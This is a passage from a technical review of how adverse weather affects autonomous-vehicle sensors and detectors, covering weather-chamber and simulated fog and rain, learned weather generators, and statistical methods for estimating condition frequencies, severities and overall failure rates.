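In a weather chamber, engineers can film the same people with the same camera, with and without fog. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, used this to check simulated fog. One hundred pedestrians walked through a staged street in PAVIN, a test hall in Clermont-Ferrand run by the French agency Cerema, first in clear air and then in fog with a visibility of 23 metres. A program used Koschmieder's law and depths from a stereo camera to add fog of the same visibility to the clear images.

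The researchers ran the YOLOv3 detector on all the images and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.65 in clear air, 0.56 in chamber fog and 0.50 or 0.51 in computed fog, depending on whether the program used the recorded visibility or the nominal 23 metres.

Segonne and Duthon describe this as a difference of about 10 per cent, but the error is larger relative to the effect of the fog itself. Chamber fog lowered the score by 0.09 and computed fog by 0.14 or 0.15, so the computation overstated the loss by more than half. The computed fog also looked thicker, which the researchers suspect was due to their estimate of the atmospheric light, an average of the brightest 10 per cent of pixels. A different estimate could make the simulation understate the loss instead.

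The result also depends on small differences in visibility. The chamber fog fluctuated, and the detector scored 0.50 at a visibility of 19 to 21 metres, 0.54 at 22, 0.59 at 23 and 0.64 at 24 to 26. The pedestrians and their positions may have differed between these groups, but an error of a metre or two in the visibility could apparently affect the score as much as the error of the simulation.

A second series, with a visibility of 10 metres, was less useful. The detector scored only 0.08 in the chamber, and it would have scored about the same on images from any program that made the pedestrians invisible. A simulator needs to be checked at severities where the detector sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

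The reliability of a score also depends on the number of test subjects. When Segonne and Duthon picked two pedestrians at random, the score in fog typically varied by 30 per cent of its mean. They needed about 15 pedestrians to bring this variation below 10 per cent. They point out that current test standards use a single certified dummy, so the choice of dummy may cause a larger error than the choice between chamber fog and computed fog.

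Chamber fog differs from fog outdoors, but all of the above treats it as the real condition. The hall is only 30 metres long, so the fog has to be extremely thick to have much effect. A pedestrian 18 metres away when visibility is 23 metres keeps about 10 per cent of the original contrast, as does one 100 metres away when visibility is 128 metres. But the distant pedestrian is less than a fifth as tall in the image, so the detection rate in the hall does not apply to the road.

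The droplets may also differ in size. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives mean diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres for the two kinds of fog in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber. The droplets in Rasshofer and colleagues' strong advection fog are much larger, and this difference matters more for a lidar than for a camera.

### Artificial rain and natural rain

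Artificial rain is harder to get right than artificial fog, because the size and speed of the drops matter as well as the amount of water. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements showing that even the amount often differs from the facility's setting. At CARISSMA, an outdoor track in Germany, a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. At PAVIN, a setting of 175 produced 139, and a setting of 17 produced 19.

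Such errors carry over into estimated failure rates. If a lidar fails at the 50-millimetre setting, an engineer who trusts the setting will look up how often it rains at 50 millimetres per hour. The lidar actually failed at 31 millimetres per hour, and rain of that intensity is more common, so the estimated failure rate will be too low.

With the facility set to drizzle, Xia and colleagues then measured the rain at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area under one group of nozzles. Average rain rates along six straight paths through the area ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour. Many drops were smaller and slower than in natural rain, possibly because the nozzles break the water into a fine spray.

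To see whether this affects a sensor, the team placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and compared the number of points on its surface, and the average reflectivity, with recordings of the same type of dummy and lidar in natural rain. Two paths gave results close to the natural range. Two others, nearer the centre of the spray, gave values near or below the bottom of that range, and the two at the edges gave too many points. Moving a test by about a metre could therefore make the same lidar look worse or better than it would in natural rain.

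The path with the most natural drops was one of those that produced too many lidar points. It scored 0.69 for similarity to natural rain, where 1 is a perfect match, while the two paths the team recommends scored 0.43 and 0.46. Evidently, either matching the drops is not enough to match the sensor's response, or the similarity score leaves out something that matters to a lidar. The recordings of natural rain stop at 20 millimetres per hour, so they cannot validate the heavy-rain settings that many facilities advertise.

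A change of equipment can reverse a trend. Xia and colleagues cite an experiment in which the number of lidar points on a target fell as artificial rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour, which the experimenters attributed to a change of nozzles. *LIBRE* (2020), which tested lidars in a Japanese weather chamber, reports another artefact, in which the streams of water appeared in the point cloud as "rain pillars". A detector could learn to ignore these pillars or mistake them for posts, and neither result would show much about how it performs in natural rain.

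*REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset made with sprinklers at CARISSMA, includes drop sizes, wind and visibility along with the sensor data. It compares the artificial rain with natural rain and with the Marshall-Palmer distribution. These measurements let later users work out what rain the sensors were exposed to, regardless of the pump setting.

### Training on simulated fog

Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors twice, once on clear-weather recordings from the Seeing Through Fog dataset and once on the same recordings with their simulated fog added at random densities. They tested both versions on the dataset's recordings of real dense fog. The table gives average precision for cars of moderate difficulty.

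| Detector | Dense fog, clear training (%) | Dense fog, training with simulated fog (%) | Clear weather, clear training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 47.4 | 77.1 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 48.0 | 76.5 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 44.0 | 75.2 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 39.1 | 74.6 |

Training on simulated fog improved all five detectors, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. That closed about 8 per cent of the average 34-point gap between clear weather and dense fog. For pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got worse. The dense-fog test contained 1,186 cars but only 490 pedestrians and 28 cyclists, so the figures for cars are the most reliable.

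A simpler fog model, which only approximates the echo from the droplets, raised the score for cars by 1.9 points on average, so most of the benefit did not require the more accurate physics. A simulation can thus help in training even if it is not accurate enough to predict a failure rate.

Results for cameras are less encouraging. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) trained detectors on up to 270,000 Waymo images, either clear or with fog added by their program Clear2Fog, and tested them on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. Mean average precision was 0.065 for the detector trained on clear images, 0.063 for the one trained on fog of a single density, and 0.059 for the one trained on mixed densities.

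The detector trained on clear images lost noticeable accuracy in simulated fog, so the fog-trained detectors would probably have outperformed it in a simulated test. In the real test, they scored slightly lower than it did. However, all three scores are so low that something other than fog may be the main problem. The training images came from a different camera and different places than the test images, whereas the lidar experiment used one dataset for both training and testing.

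Mohamed and Huang then trained the detectors further on real fog. With the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, the detectors that had started on Clear2Fog images scored 0.245 and 0.249, while a detector trained only on real fog scored 0.255, so starting on simulated fog lowered the score. With a learning rate ten times as high, the detectors that had started on Clear2Fog did better than the one trained only on real fog, and the best scored 0.267.

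That best result, an improvement of 0.012, came from an older simulated dataset, Multifog KITTI. The best improvement with Clear2Fog was 0.006. Mohamed and Huang compared learning rates on the test images, and they appear to have tried only the usual rate for the detector trained on real fog alone. Both choices favour the detectors that started on simulated fog. They also did not train a detector on clear Waymo images before the real fog, so any benefit could come from the extra driving scenes rather than the simulated fog.

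The same work shows that simulated fog can look more realistic without producing a much better detector. In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged Clear2Fog more realistic than Multifog KITTI 93 per cent of the time. Yet detectors trained on the two kinds of fog performed about equally well after further training on real fog. Detectors may not depend on flaws that people notice, such as a blue tint or a sky that is too clear.

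Retraining on simulated darkness likewise brought almost no gain on the real night images in *AegisBench*.

### Weather from learned generators

A neural network can learn from recordings what bad weather looks like, instead of calculating what fog or rain does to light. Many recent generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real images or point clouds, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a new scene, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps. A text prompt such as "heavy rain", a map and the positions of the vehicles can guide each step.

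A setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt counts. In the usual form, the network estimates the noise with the prompt (e₁) and without it (e₀), and the program uses

e = e₀ + g (e₁ − e₀)

At g = 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the prompt's influence and usually reduce variety.

*WeatherGen* (2025) uses a single diffusion network to generate lidar data for fog, snow and rain. Its point clouds resembled the real ones in the Seeing Through Fog dataset more closely than those from physics-based simulators did. However, a generator trained on real recordings has an advantage in such a comparison and may do less well with a different lidar. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines a physical model with a learned one to simulate rain and snow, and reports that training on the simulated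 data improved object detection.

The 2026 paper scores its point clouds in four ways. Mean squared error and structural similarity compare a generated scan with a real one position by position. The other two compare distributions, such as how often each intensity occurs. If P(i) is the share of real points with intensity i and Q(i) the share of generated points, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

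KL = Σ P(i) ln (P(i) / Q(i))

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the generated values would have to move to match the real ones. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If every real point had an intensity of 10 and every generated point 12, the distance would be 2.

None of these scores measures whether a detector makes the same mistakes on generated data as on real data. A pedestrian may account for only 100 of the 100,000 points in a point cloud. If the generator leaves the pedestrian out, the distribution of intensities hardly changes, even though the most important object is missing from the test scene.

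World models generate whole driving scenes, often for several sensors at once. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) tests whether a weather prompt also changes the lidar data. The team changed only the sentence about the weather in the description of one highway scene. With a prompt for sunny weather, 58.7 per cent of the laser pulses gave a valid return. The share fell to 43.4 per cent for rain, 47.8 per cent for fog and 54.3 per cent for snow. Rain mainly removed points on the nearby road, and fog removed points more than 50 metres away.

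Those patterns are physically plausible, but their strengths are harder to accept. Rain removed 26 per cent of the returns, while a hurricane removed only 18 or 19 per cent, about the same as drizzle. The prompt contains no rain rate or visibility, so there is nothing to check these figures against. One scene is also not enough to tell whether the prompt has a consistent effect or the results are peculiar to that road.

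Generators may also change things that should stay the same. Uřičář and colleagues guarded against this by blending their generated lens dirt into the original image, but a generator that redraws a whole street as a night scene has no such safeguard unless its designers add one. If it erases 2 per cent of the pedestrians but their labels remain, a detector that really misses 1 per cent will appear to miss about 3 per cent. The detector can also appear better than it is, if the generator draws pedestrians more clearly than a camera would record them in the dark.

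A second detector can filter out faulty generated images by discarding those in which it cannot find the labelled objects, but it will also discard images in which the fog or darkness has correctly hidden a pedestrian. A safety test needs those images. Comparing object outlines before and after the change, or having people inspect a sample, is slower but less likely to remove them.

Generators may also simulate rare weather poorly because their training recordings contain little of it. Segonne and Duthon note that foggy images make up only 0.18 per cent of BDD100K. A generator trained on such a collection would have very few examples of dense fog, so it might produce milder fog instead, or fog that looks dense but has the wrong effect on distant objects. Developers can check this by withholding real recordings of severe weather from training and comparing a detector's misses on them with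 its misses on generated scenes of the same visibility.

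## Estimating how often conditions occur and how severe they are

A failure rate also depends on how often each condition occurs where the vehicles drive and how severe it gets, and published figures are hard to rely on. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) states that thick fog occurs during only 0.01 per cent of typical driving in North America, and that even in foggy regions visibility falls below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. It cites *On the roles of circulation and aerosols in the decline of mist* (van Oldenborgh, Yiou and Vautard, 2010), but that study of 329 European weather stations contains neither figure. It does not cover North America, and it leaves out visibility below 50 metres because too few stations report it.

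Engineers can instead make their own estimates from weather records, the position of the sun and vehicle logs.

### Weather-station records

A weather station reports quantities such as visibility, rainfall and cloud cover at fixed times. To turn the reports into an exposure, an engineer sorts them by place, month and hour, and weights each group by the share of driving that the fleet does in it:

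exposure = Σ w(k) p(k)

Here k is a combination of place, month and hour, w(k) is its share of the fleet's operating time, and p(k) is the share of station reports for k that show the condition.

Suppose a station reports fog 6 per cent of the time between 05:00 and 08:00, and 0.5 per cent of the time during the rest of the day. The average over all hours is 1.2 per cent. An airport shuttle that does 40 per cent of its driving between 05:00 and 08:00 is exposed to fog for 2.7 per cent of its driving time, while a delivery van that works from 09:00 to 15:00 is exposed for 0.5 per cent.

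The mileage weights can be as hard to find as the weather data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that crash rates by time of day have been difficult to calculate for human drivers because mileage data by time of day were lacking, and they use a new source of mileage data to fill the gap. The operator of an automated fleet has this information for its own vehicles, but not for a city where it has not yet driven.

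Fog frequency can differ greatly between nearby places. Two studies of places in the Italian region of Lazio cover the same 25 years, 1990 to 2014. *New Astronomical, Meteorological and Geological Study of the "Torre Spaccata District"* (2026) counts 254 fog days in a district of Rome, about 10 a year. *New Astronomical, Meteorological and Geological Study of Montefiascone (VT)* (2021) gives an average of 37 a year for a town beside a lake. The Rome study also reports an average of 2 fog days a month, which contradicts its count, since 254 days in 300 months is 0.85 a month.

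Exposure to fog depends on how long the fog lasts as well as on the number of fog days, because a fog day may contain one foggy hour or ten. Montefiascone is foggy for 1.3 per cent of the year if fog lasts 3 hours on each fog day, and for 4.2 per cent if it lasts 10 hours.

Long gaps between reports can also distort estimates of how often fog occurs. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues used reports made every six hours. A fog bank that lasts two hours has only a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a report, so a count of fog banks or fog days will be too low. The share of reports with fog is a better estimate of the share of time with fog, as long as fog is equally common at the reporting hours and between them. That may not be true, because fog often forms overnight and clears during the morning.

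*Analyzing 50 years of major fog events across the central coastal plain* (2020) uses Israeli reports made every three hours and counts fog that appears in only one report as lasting one hour. Such fog could have lasted up to six hours, and each report represents three hours on average, so the one-hour rule probably understates the total time in fog.

Stations also tend to be at particular kinds of sites. About two thirds of the 329 European stations are at airports or airfields. *Detecting fog where satellite systems are limited* (2018) notes that instruments that measure visibility with a light beam are so expensive that only sites such as airports have them, and that satellites can miss ground fog beneath higher cloud. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) gives the example of a station at 3,553 feet on Mount Umunhum in California. Most clouds in the area are between 1,500 and 2,500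 feet, so the station gives no information about the fog below it.

No weather station records spray from other vehicles or dirt on a lens. An estimate based only on station records would leave both out.

### Darkness and low sun

Engineers can calculate the position of the sun for any place and time. Its elevation h above the horizon follows from

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

where φ is the latitude, δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day (between −23.4 and 23.4 degrees), and H is the time from solar noon at 15 degrees per hour.

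For Hamburg, at 53.6 degrees north, the formula puts the sun more than 6 degrees below the horizon for 43 per cent of the hours in a year. This is roughly when people need artificial light outdoors. This darkness lasts 15.1 hours on 21 December and 5.2 hours on 21 June. The delivery van that works from 9:00 to 15:00 does not drive in the dark, even in December.

Low-sun glare takes more steps, because the sun has to be in front of the camera and nothing may block it:

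1. **Elevation.** In Hamburg the sun is between 0 and 15 degrees above a flat horizon for 18 per cent of all hours, or about 1,600 hours a year.
2. **Road heading.** Suppose glare requires the sun to be within 20 degrees of the direction of travel. If the fleet's roads run evenly in all directions, this is true for 40 of 360 degrees, which leaves 2.0 per cent of hours.
3. **Terrain and buildings.** A row of houses that rises 10 metres above the camera at a distance of 50 metres hides the sun up to an elevation of 11 degrees. If such obstacles hide the sun half the time, 1.0 per cent remains.
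4. **Cloud.** If cloud covers the sun for 60 per cent of the remaining time, the result is 0.4 per cent.

A vehicle that drives 2,000 hours a year, spread evenly over the day and night, would then spend about 8 hours in glare. The shares for buildings and cloud are invented, but an engineer can replace them with values from a 3D map and a weather station's cloud record. The result also depends on the fleet's driving times and routes. A commuter who drives east after sunrise and west before sunset faces the low sun far more often than a vehicle whose driving is spread evenly.

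The calculation covers only direct sunlight. Reflections from wet roads and windows also depend on surfaces that most maps do not describe, and glare from headlights depends on traffic. Measurements of the share of driving time with glare could be used to check such a calculation, but they seem to be rare.

### Vehicle logs

Vehicles record conditions on the roads they use. In *Windshield wipers on connected vehicles produce high-accuracy rainfall maps*, Bartos, Park and colleagues (2019) tested how well wiper use indicates rain. They checked data from almost 70 cars during three summer storms in 2014 against dashboard video, in which a person could see whether drops were landing on the windscreen.

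| Source | Rain correctly detected (%) | Dry weather correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain gauges | 44.5 | 96.7 |
| Weather radar | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| Wipers | 93.1 | 98.2 |

The gauges missed more than half of the rain, partly because they stood some distance from the cars and reported only five-minute averages, whereas wipers respond within seconds. Adding the wiper data to a radar map also made the map better at predicting whether it was raining on a car whose data the team had left out. The area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, rose from 0.878 to 0.957.

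Wiper speed was a poor guide to how hard it was raining. Bartos and colleagues point out that many newer cars have optical rain sensors that could measure the intensity directly. They also suggest using a camera to count the drops on the windscreen, but did not test this.

Waymo uses its vehicles as mobile weather stations. Its engineers combined data from the cars' own sensors with readings from dedicated visibility sensors to measure visibility numerically, and used the results to map fog as it moved across San Francisco. The cars also detected drizzle that wet the road but did not show up on the local weather radar. Waymo gives no error figures for its visibility measure, so outside engineers cannot tell how accurate it is.

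Soiling alarms can supply the mean clean and dirty times in the formula for dirty time. However, they record only the dirt that the vehicle's software detects, and gaps in a log can leave out further cases, just as Tesla's crashes may have been under-reported.

### Inferring severity from the degraded data

Estimating severity from a log is the inverse of applying a corruption operator. The engineer has the degraded data and wants to know the visibility, the rain rate or the dirty area. This is difficult because the clean data are unknown. For example, a pale, low-contrast image may show a dark wall in fog or a grey wall in clear air.

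For fog in a camera image, one solution is to compare two similar objects at different distances. If both have the same brightness J in clear air, J cancels out of Koschmieder's law, which leaves

β = ln[(A − I₁) / (A − I₂)] / (d₂ − d₁)

I₁ and I₂ are the objects' brightnesses in the image, d₁ and d₂ are their distances, and A is the brightness of the fog. In the earlier example, a black car had a brightness of 101 at 10 metres and 191 at 50 metres, with A at 200. From these values, the formula gives the correct extinction coefficient of 0.06 per metre and a visibility of 50 metres.

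The result is sensitive to A, which the program also has to estimate. If it uses 205 instead of 200, the calculated visibility is 60 metres. Using an object at 25 metres instead of 50 reduces the error, giving 54 metres. The more distant object has almost the same brightness as the fog, so a small mistake in A has a large effect.

Lens dirt is easier to separate from the scene because it stays in the same place. Even so, Beránek and colleagues' best network mislabelled 6 per cent of pixels, which may be too many for measuring a small dirty area. If every error confused clean and dirty pixels, and both kinds were mislabelled at the same rate, a perfectly clean lens would appear 6 per cent dirty.

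Fog removes the most distant lidar points first. In *MUSES* (2024), a driving dataset, 12.7 per cent of lidar points were more than 40 metres away in clear weather, compared with 3.3 per cent in fog. In rain, however, the share was 14.3 per cent, higher than in clear weather. The recordings probably show different streets, and a wide road has more distant surfaces than a narrow one, so the share of distant points alone is a poor measure of severity.

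Karlsson, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar*, avoid this problem by removing the scene. Their method works as follows:

1. It deletes all points that belong to known objects, so that only false points remain, and keeps those in a box around the sensor.
2. For each scan, it calculates the number of points, their average intensity, their average distance and how strongly they cluster.
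3. It takes the mean and standard deviation of these four values over a series of scans, which gives eight numbers.
4. A tree of small statistical models first estimates which range the rain rate falls in. A separate model for each range then estimates the rate and its uncertainty.

The ranges are necessary because heavier rain does not simply produce more false points. It also changes their pattern.

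The team tested the method in a Japanese rain hall at settings of 15, 30 and 50 millimetres per hour, using a disdrometer (a laser instrument that measures falling drops) as the reference. The root mean square error was 2.42 millimetres per hour after they discarded the 4.5 per cent of estimates with the highest uncertainty. An earlier method, which was based on the physics of scattering and used a different lidar, had a relative error of 55 per cent.

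An error of 2.42 millimetres per hour is about 5 per cent of the rate at the highest setting. The same error in drizzle of 2 millimetres per hour would be larger than the rate itself, and light rain is much more common than heavy rain. The disdrometer may also be wrong, since Karlsson and colleagues cite a finding that similar instruments read 19 to 37 per cent too high. Karlsson and colleagues expect each trained model to work only with the type of lidar it was trained on. Their 20-second validation segments came from the middle of the recordings, so the training data included nearly the same rain, and accuracy in natural rain could be lower.

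Some severity measures depend on both the weather and the sensor. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) defines p-visibility as the distance at which a lidar's probability of perceiving an object has fallen to p. If each metre of snowfall blocked 2 per cent of the pulses that reached it, the lidar's 5 per cent visibility would be about 150 metres. This measure helps predict failures, but a new lidar would have a different p-visibility in the same snowfall, so existing records would not apply to it.

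### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Every detector of rain, fog or dirt misses some cases and raises some false alarms. If the condition holds for a share s of the time, the detector reports it for a share

observed share = s × detection rate + (1 − s) × false alarm rate

Solving for s gives

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose software reports a dirty lens 3 per cent of the time, detects 90 per cent of real dirt and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. The true share of time the lens is dirty is then (3 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 1.1 per cent. If the false alarm rate is 3 per cent, the true share is zero, because false alarms alone account for every report. A false alarm rate above 3 per cent would give a negative share, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

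Developers therefore need to know the false alarm rate very precisely when a condition is rare. Suppose they measured it on 200 independent drives with a clean lens, checked one moment in each, and found 4 false alarms. The estimate is 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 5.0 per cent. The true share of dirty time could then be anywhere from zero to 2.7 per cent. More tests with lenses known to be clean would narrow this range, but more months of fleet data would not.

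The correction also shows that a poor detector can appear accurate. If it rains during 8 per cent of driving time, the rates that Bartos and colleagues measured imply that wipers would indicate rain 9.1 per cent of the time, radar 9.5 per cent and gauges 6.6 per cent. The gauges' figure is only slightly less accurate than the wipers', even though the gauges miss more than half of the rain, because their false alarms offset many of the misses. If an engineer used the gauges to select rainy recordings for a test, nearly half of those recordings would be dry.

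The two rates have to hold in the conditions where the fleet operates. Bartos and colleagues measured theirs on three stormy days, when the dry periods were close to the rain. Radar would probably produce fewer false alarms on a cloudless day, so applying the correction to a whole year could remove too much rain from the estimate.

### Counting episodes

Images from the same fog bank show much the same fog, so the number of images is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. Bijelic and colleagues labelled about 1,000 images of dense fog, taking every hundredth image from a sensor that recorded 10 per second. These images cover about 2.8 hours. Their recordings were between 5 and 60 minutes long, so if fog filled each recording, the images come from between 3 and 33 recordings. The team split its training and test data by recording instead of by image.

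The effective sample size expresses this as a number. If n images come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between images in the same group, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

With 1,000 images from 10 fog banks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 20. With a correlation of 1 it is 10, the number of fog banks.

Episodes are also more closely related to system failures than single images are. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that if sudden glare causes a missed detection in a single image, object tracking will very likely correct it.

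To count episodes, an engineer needs a rule for when one ends. If visibility rises from 900 to 1,100 metres for a minute and then falls back, a strict threshold of 1,000 metres splits one fog episode into two. A common solution is to require a minimum gap, such as 30 minutes, between episodes.

A condition's rate is the number of episodes divided by the operating time. A fleet that meets 9 fog banks in 3,000 hours has a rate of 0.003 per hour. If the fog banks are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.0014 to 0.0057 per hour, so the upper limit is about four times the lower.

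Some conditions will not appear in the log at all. If a condition has probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of

p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3 / n

After 300 independent drives without freezing fog, an engineer can say that it occurs on at most 1 per cent of drives. For a rate per hour, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of hours driven without it.

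The 3/n rule also applies to failures. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, consider a limit of one serious outcome in 10 million tests. Completing 10 million tests without a serious outcome doesn't prove that a vehicle meets this limit, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would do the same 37 per cent of the time. By the rule, proof would take 30 million tests without a serious outcome.

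The rule's weak point is its assumption that the drives are independent. If all 300 drives took place in one July, they provide no information about freezing fog in January.

### Severities beyond the data

The most dangerous fog or rain may be more severe than anything in the log. Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a value above u exceeds it by more than z is

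(1 + γ z / σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ determines how quickly the probability falls. If γ is negative, the excess has a maximum. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−z / σ). If γ is positive, very large values remain possible.

De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, use this to interpret a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. The regulation requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it does not define "foreseeable" numerically. They propose a threshold ε in occurrences per hour. A severity is foreseeable if events at least that severe occur more often than ε. If values above u occur λ times per hour, the limit is

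x = u + (σ / γ) [(λ / ε)^γ − 1]

The method was tested on how hard the vehicle in front brakes. In 63 hours of driving, that vehicle slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times per hour. The threshold u was set at 1.18 metres per second squared, which a tenth of the events exceeded, and the distribution fitted above it had a shape of 0.051 and a scale of 0.36. The resulting limit was 2.34 metres per second squared with ε at 0.1 per hour, and 3.36 with ε at 0.01 per hour.

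A second method, kernel density estimation, gave limits of 3.01 and 5.41 from the same data. It also takes the vehicle's speed into account, so the two methods do not estimate exactly the same thing, but much of the difference between their limits probably comes from the extrapolation. De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that the kernel method is imprecise beyond the most extreme observation. They estimate that about 1/ε hours of data are needed, which is 100 hours for the lower threshold, but they had 63 hours.

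The method also applies to weather if each episode contributes one value, such as its highest rain rate or, for fog, its highest extinction coefficient. Suppose that in 10,000 hours of driving a fleet encounters 200 rain episodes that peak above 10 millimetres per hour, and the fitted scale parameter is 8. The table gives the foreseeable peak rain rate for three values of the shape parameter.

| Shape γ | ε = 1 in 10,000 hours | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
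|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 36 mm per hour | 44 mm per hour |
| 0 | 52 mm per hour | 89 mm per hour |
| 0.2 | 85 mm per hour | 260 mm per hour |

The three shapes differ by a factor of about two within the range of the data, and by a factor of six a hundred times further out. Two hundred episodes are too few to determine the shape reliably. Long records from weather stations contain many more storms, so they help even if the station is not on the fleet's routes.

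The choice of ε depends on how much risk is acceptable. De Gelder and Op den Camp used 0.1 and 0.01 only for illustration and suggest much lower values for large fleets. With ε set to 0.01 per hour, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 2,000 hours a year would meet conditions beyond the limit about 200,000 times a year.

### Avoided storms, seasons and a changing climate

Vehicle logs cover only the weather in which someone chose to drive. Suppose storms occur 2 per cent of the time and an operator keeps its vehicles in the depot for 80 per cent of them. The log will show storms during about 0.4 per cent of driving time. That figure is correct for the current service, but if the operator later decides to drive through every storm, storm exposure will rise fivefold. Predicting this increase requires a weather record that includes the hours the vehicles spent in the depot.

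Operators also choose which cities their vehicles drive in. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 170.7 million miles that Waymo's vehicles drove without a human driver up to December 2025, all in four metropolitan areas. Even a log of that size provides little information about snow if those areas rarely get any.

Research datasets overrepresent bad weather when a team goes looking for it. Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 kilometres in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Dense fog makes up about 9 per cent of their labelled road images, and rain or snow about 35 per cent. These percentages do not measure exposure, the share of driving that takes place in each condition. The 1.4 million recorded images cover only 39 hours, and driving 10,000 kilometres in that time would require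 an average speed of more than 250 kilometres per hour, so the recordings must leave out much of the driving. The team also selected images for labelling with the aim of balancing the types of scene.

Other datasets barely include some conditions. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) notes that fog is hard to find during data collection because it seldom lasts long, and that datasets seriously lack examples of strong light and dirty sensors.

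A log that covers only part of a year can give a badly wrong estimate of how often a condition occurs. In the Rome district, 98 of the 254 fog days fell in January and 4 in July, so 12.6 per cent of January days were foggy, compared with 0.5 per cent of July days. Even a full year is not always enough, because fog also varies from year to year. Montefiascone had 78 fog days in 1992 and 18 in 2011.

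Long records average out such variation but may not reflect the current climate. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that the number of days with visibility below 200 metres halved in large parts of Europe between 1976 and 2006. They attribute part of the decline to cleaner air, because fog droplets form on pollution particles, and expect fog to keep becoming rarer. If the decline was steady, the average over those 31 years overstates the frequency at the end of the period by 50 per cent.

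The trend is less certain for any one place. In winter, only 37 per cent of the stations showed a statistically significant decline in dense fog (at the 10 per cent level). Changes in equipment can also look like changes in the weather. The team discarded Dutch data from 2002 onwards because the switch to automatic stations caused a visible break in the records.

An engineer therefore has to choose between a long record that may be out of date and a short one that may be skewed by unusual years. One reasonable approach is to estimate the average frequency from roughly the last ten years and use the worst year in the whole record as a stress test. At Montefiascone, the worst year had more than twice the average number of fog days.

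## Calculating a failure rate from frequencies, severities and test results

An engineer who knows how often each condition occurs, and how often the system fails in it, can combine these figures with the law of total probability. If p(c) is the exposure to condition c and f(c) is the probability of failure in that condition, then

P(failure) = Σ p(c) f(c)

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover all operating time, so clear weather has to be one of them.

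Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather, 5 per cent in rain and 40 per cent in dense fog. Clear weather makes up 92 per cent of operating time, rain 7.9 per cent and dense fog 0.1 per cent. The overall miss rate is

0.92 × 1 + 0.079 × 5 + 0.001 × 40 = 1.4 per cent

A benchmark that weights the three conditions equally, as the mean corruption error does with its corruptions, would give a miss rate of 15 per cent. The result would not change if the operator moved the vehicles to a port with dense fog 2 per cent of the time, although the overall miss rate there would be 2.1 per cent.

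Strictly, the weights should be shares of encounters with pedestrians, not shares of time. If fewer people walk in the rain, the weight for rain should be smaller than its share of time.

The overall miss rate is a poor measure of the danger in fog. The system has a 40 per cent chance of missing a pedestrian in dense fog, but fog accounts for only 3 per cent of all misses. If a software update halved the miss rate in clear weather and doubled it in fog, to 80 per cent, the overall rate would fall from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent.

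Each condition also varies in severity. With f(c, s) as the probability of failure in condition c at severity s, the sum becomes

P(failure) = Σ p(c) ∫ p(s | c) f(c, s) ds

In practice, an engineer divides the severities into bands, such as ranges of visibility, multiplies the failure rate in each band by the band's frequency, and adds up the results. Testing only at the average severity can give a very different answer. Suppose the extinction coefficient is 0.01 per metre during half of all foggy time and 0.05 during the other half, and the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in the thin fog and 60 per cent in the thick fog. The average miss rate is 31 per cent. At the average coefficient of 0.03, the detector might miss 10 per cent, because its miss rate rises steeply only in thicker fog.

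Measured miss rates can cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports that a detector's miss rate for a vehicle rose from 0.04 in clean images to 0.97 under the strongest artificial noise. A single figure for "noise" would be of little use without the distribution of the noise's severity.

### From missed frames to crashes

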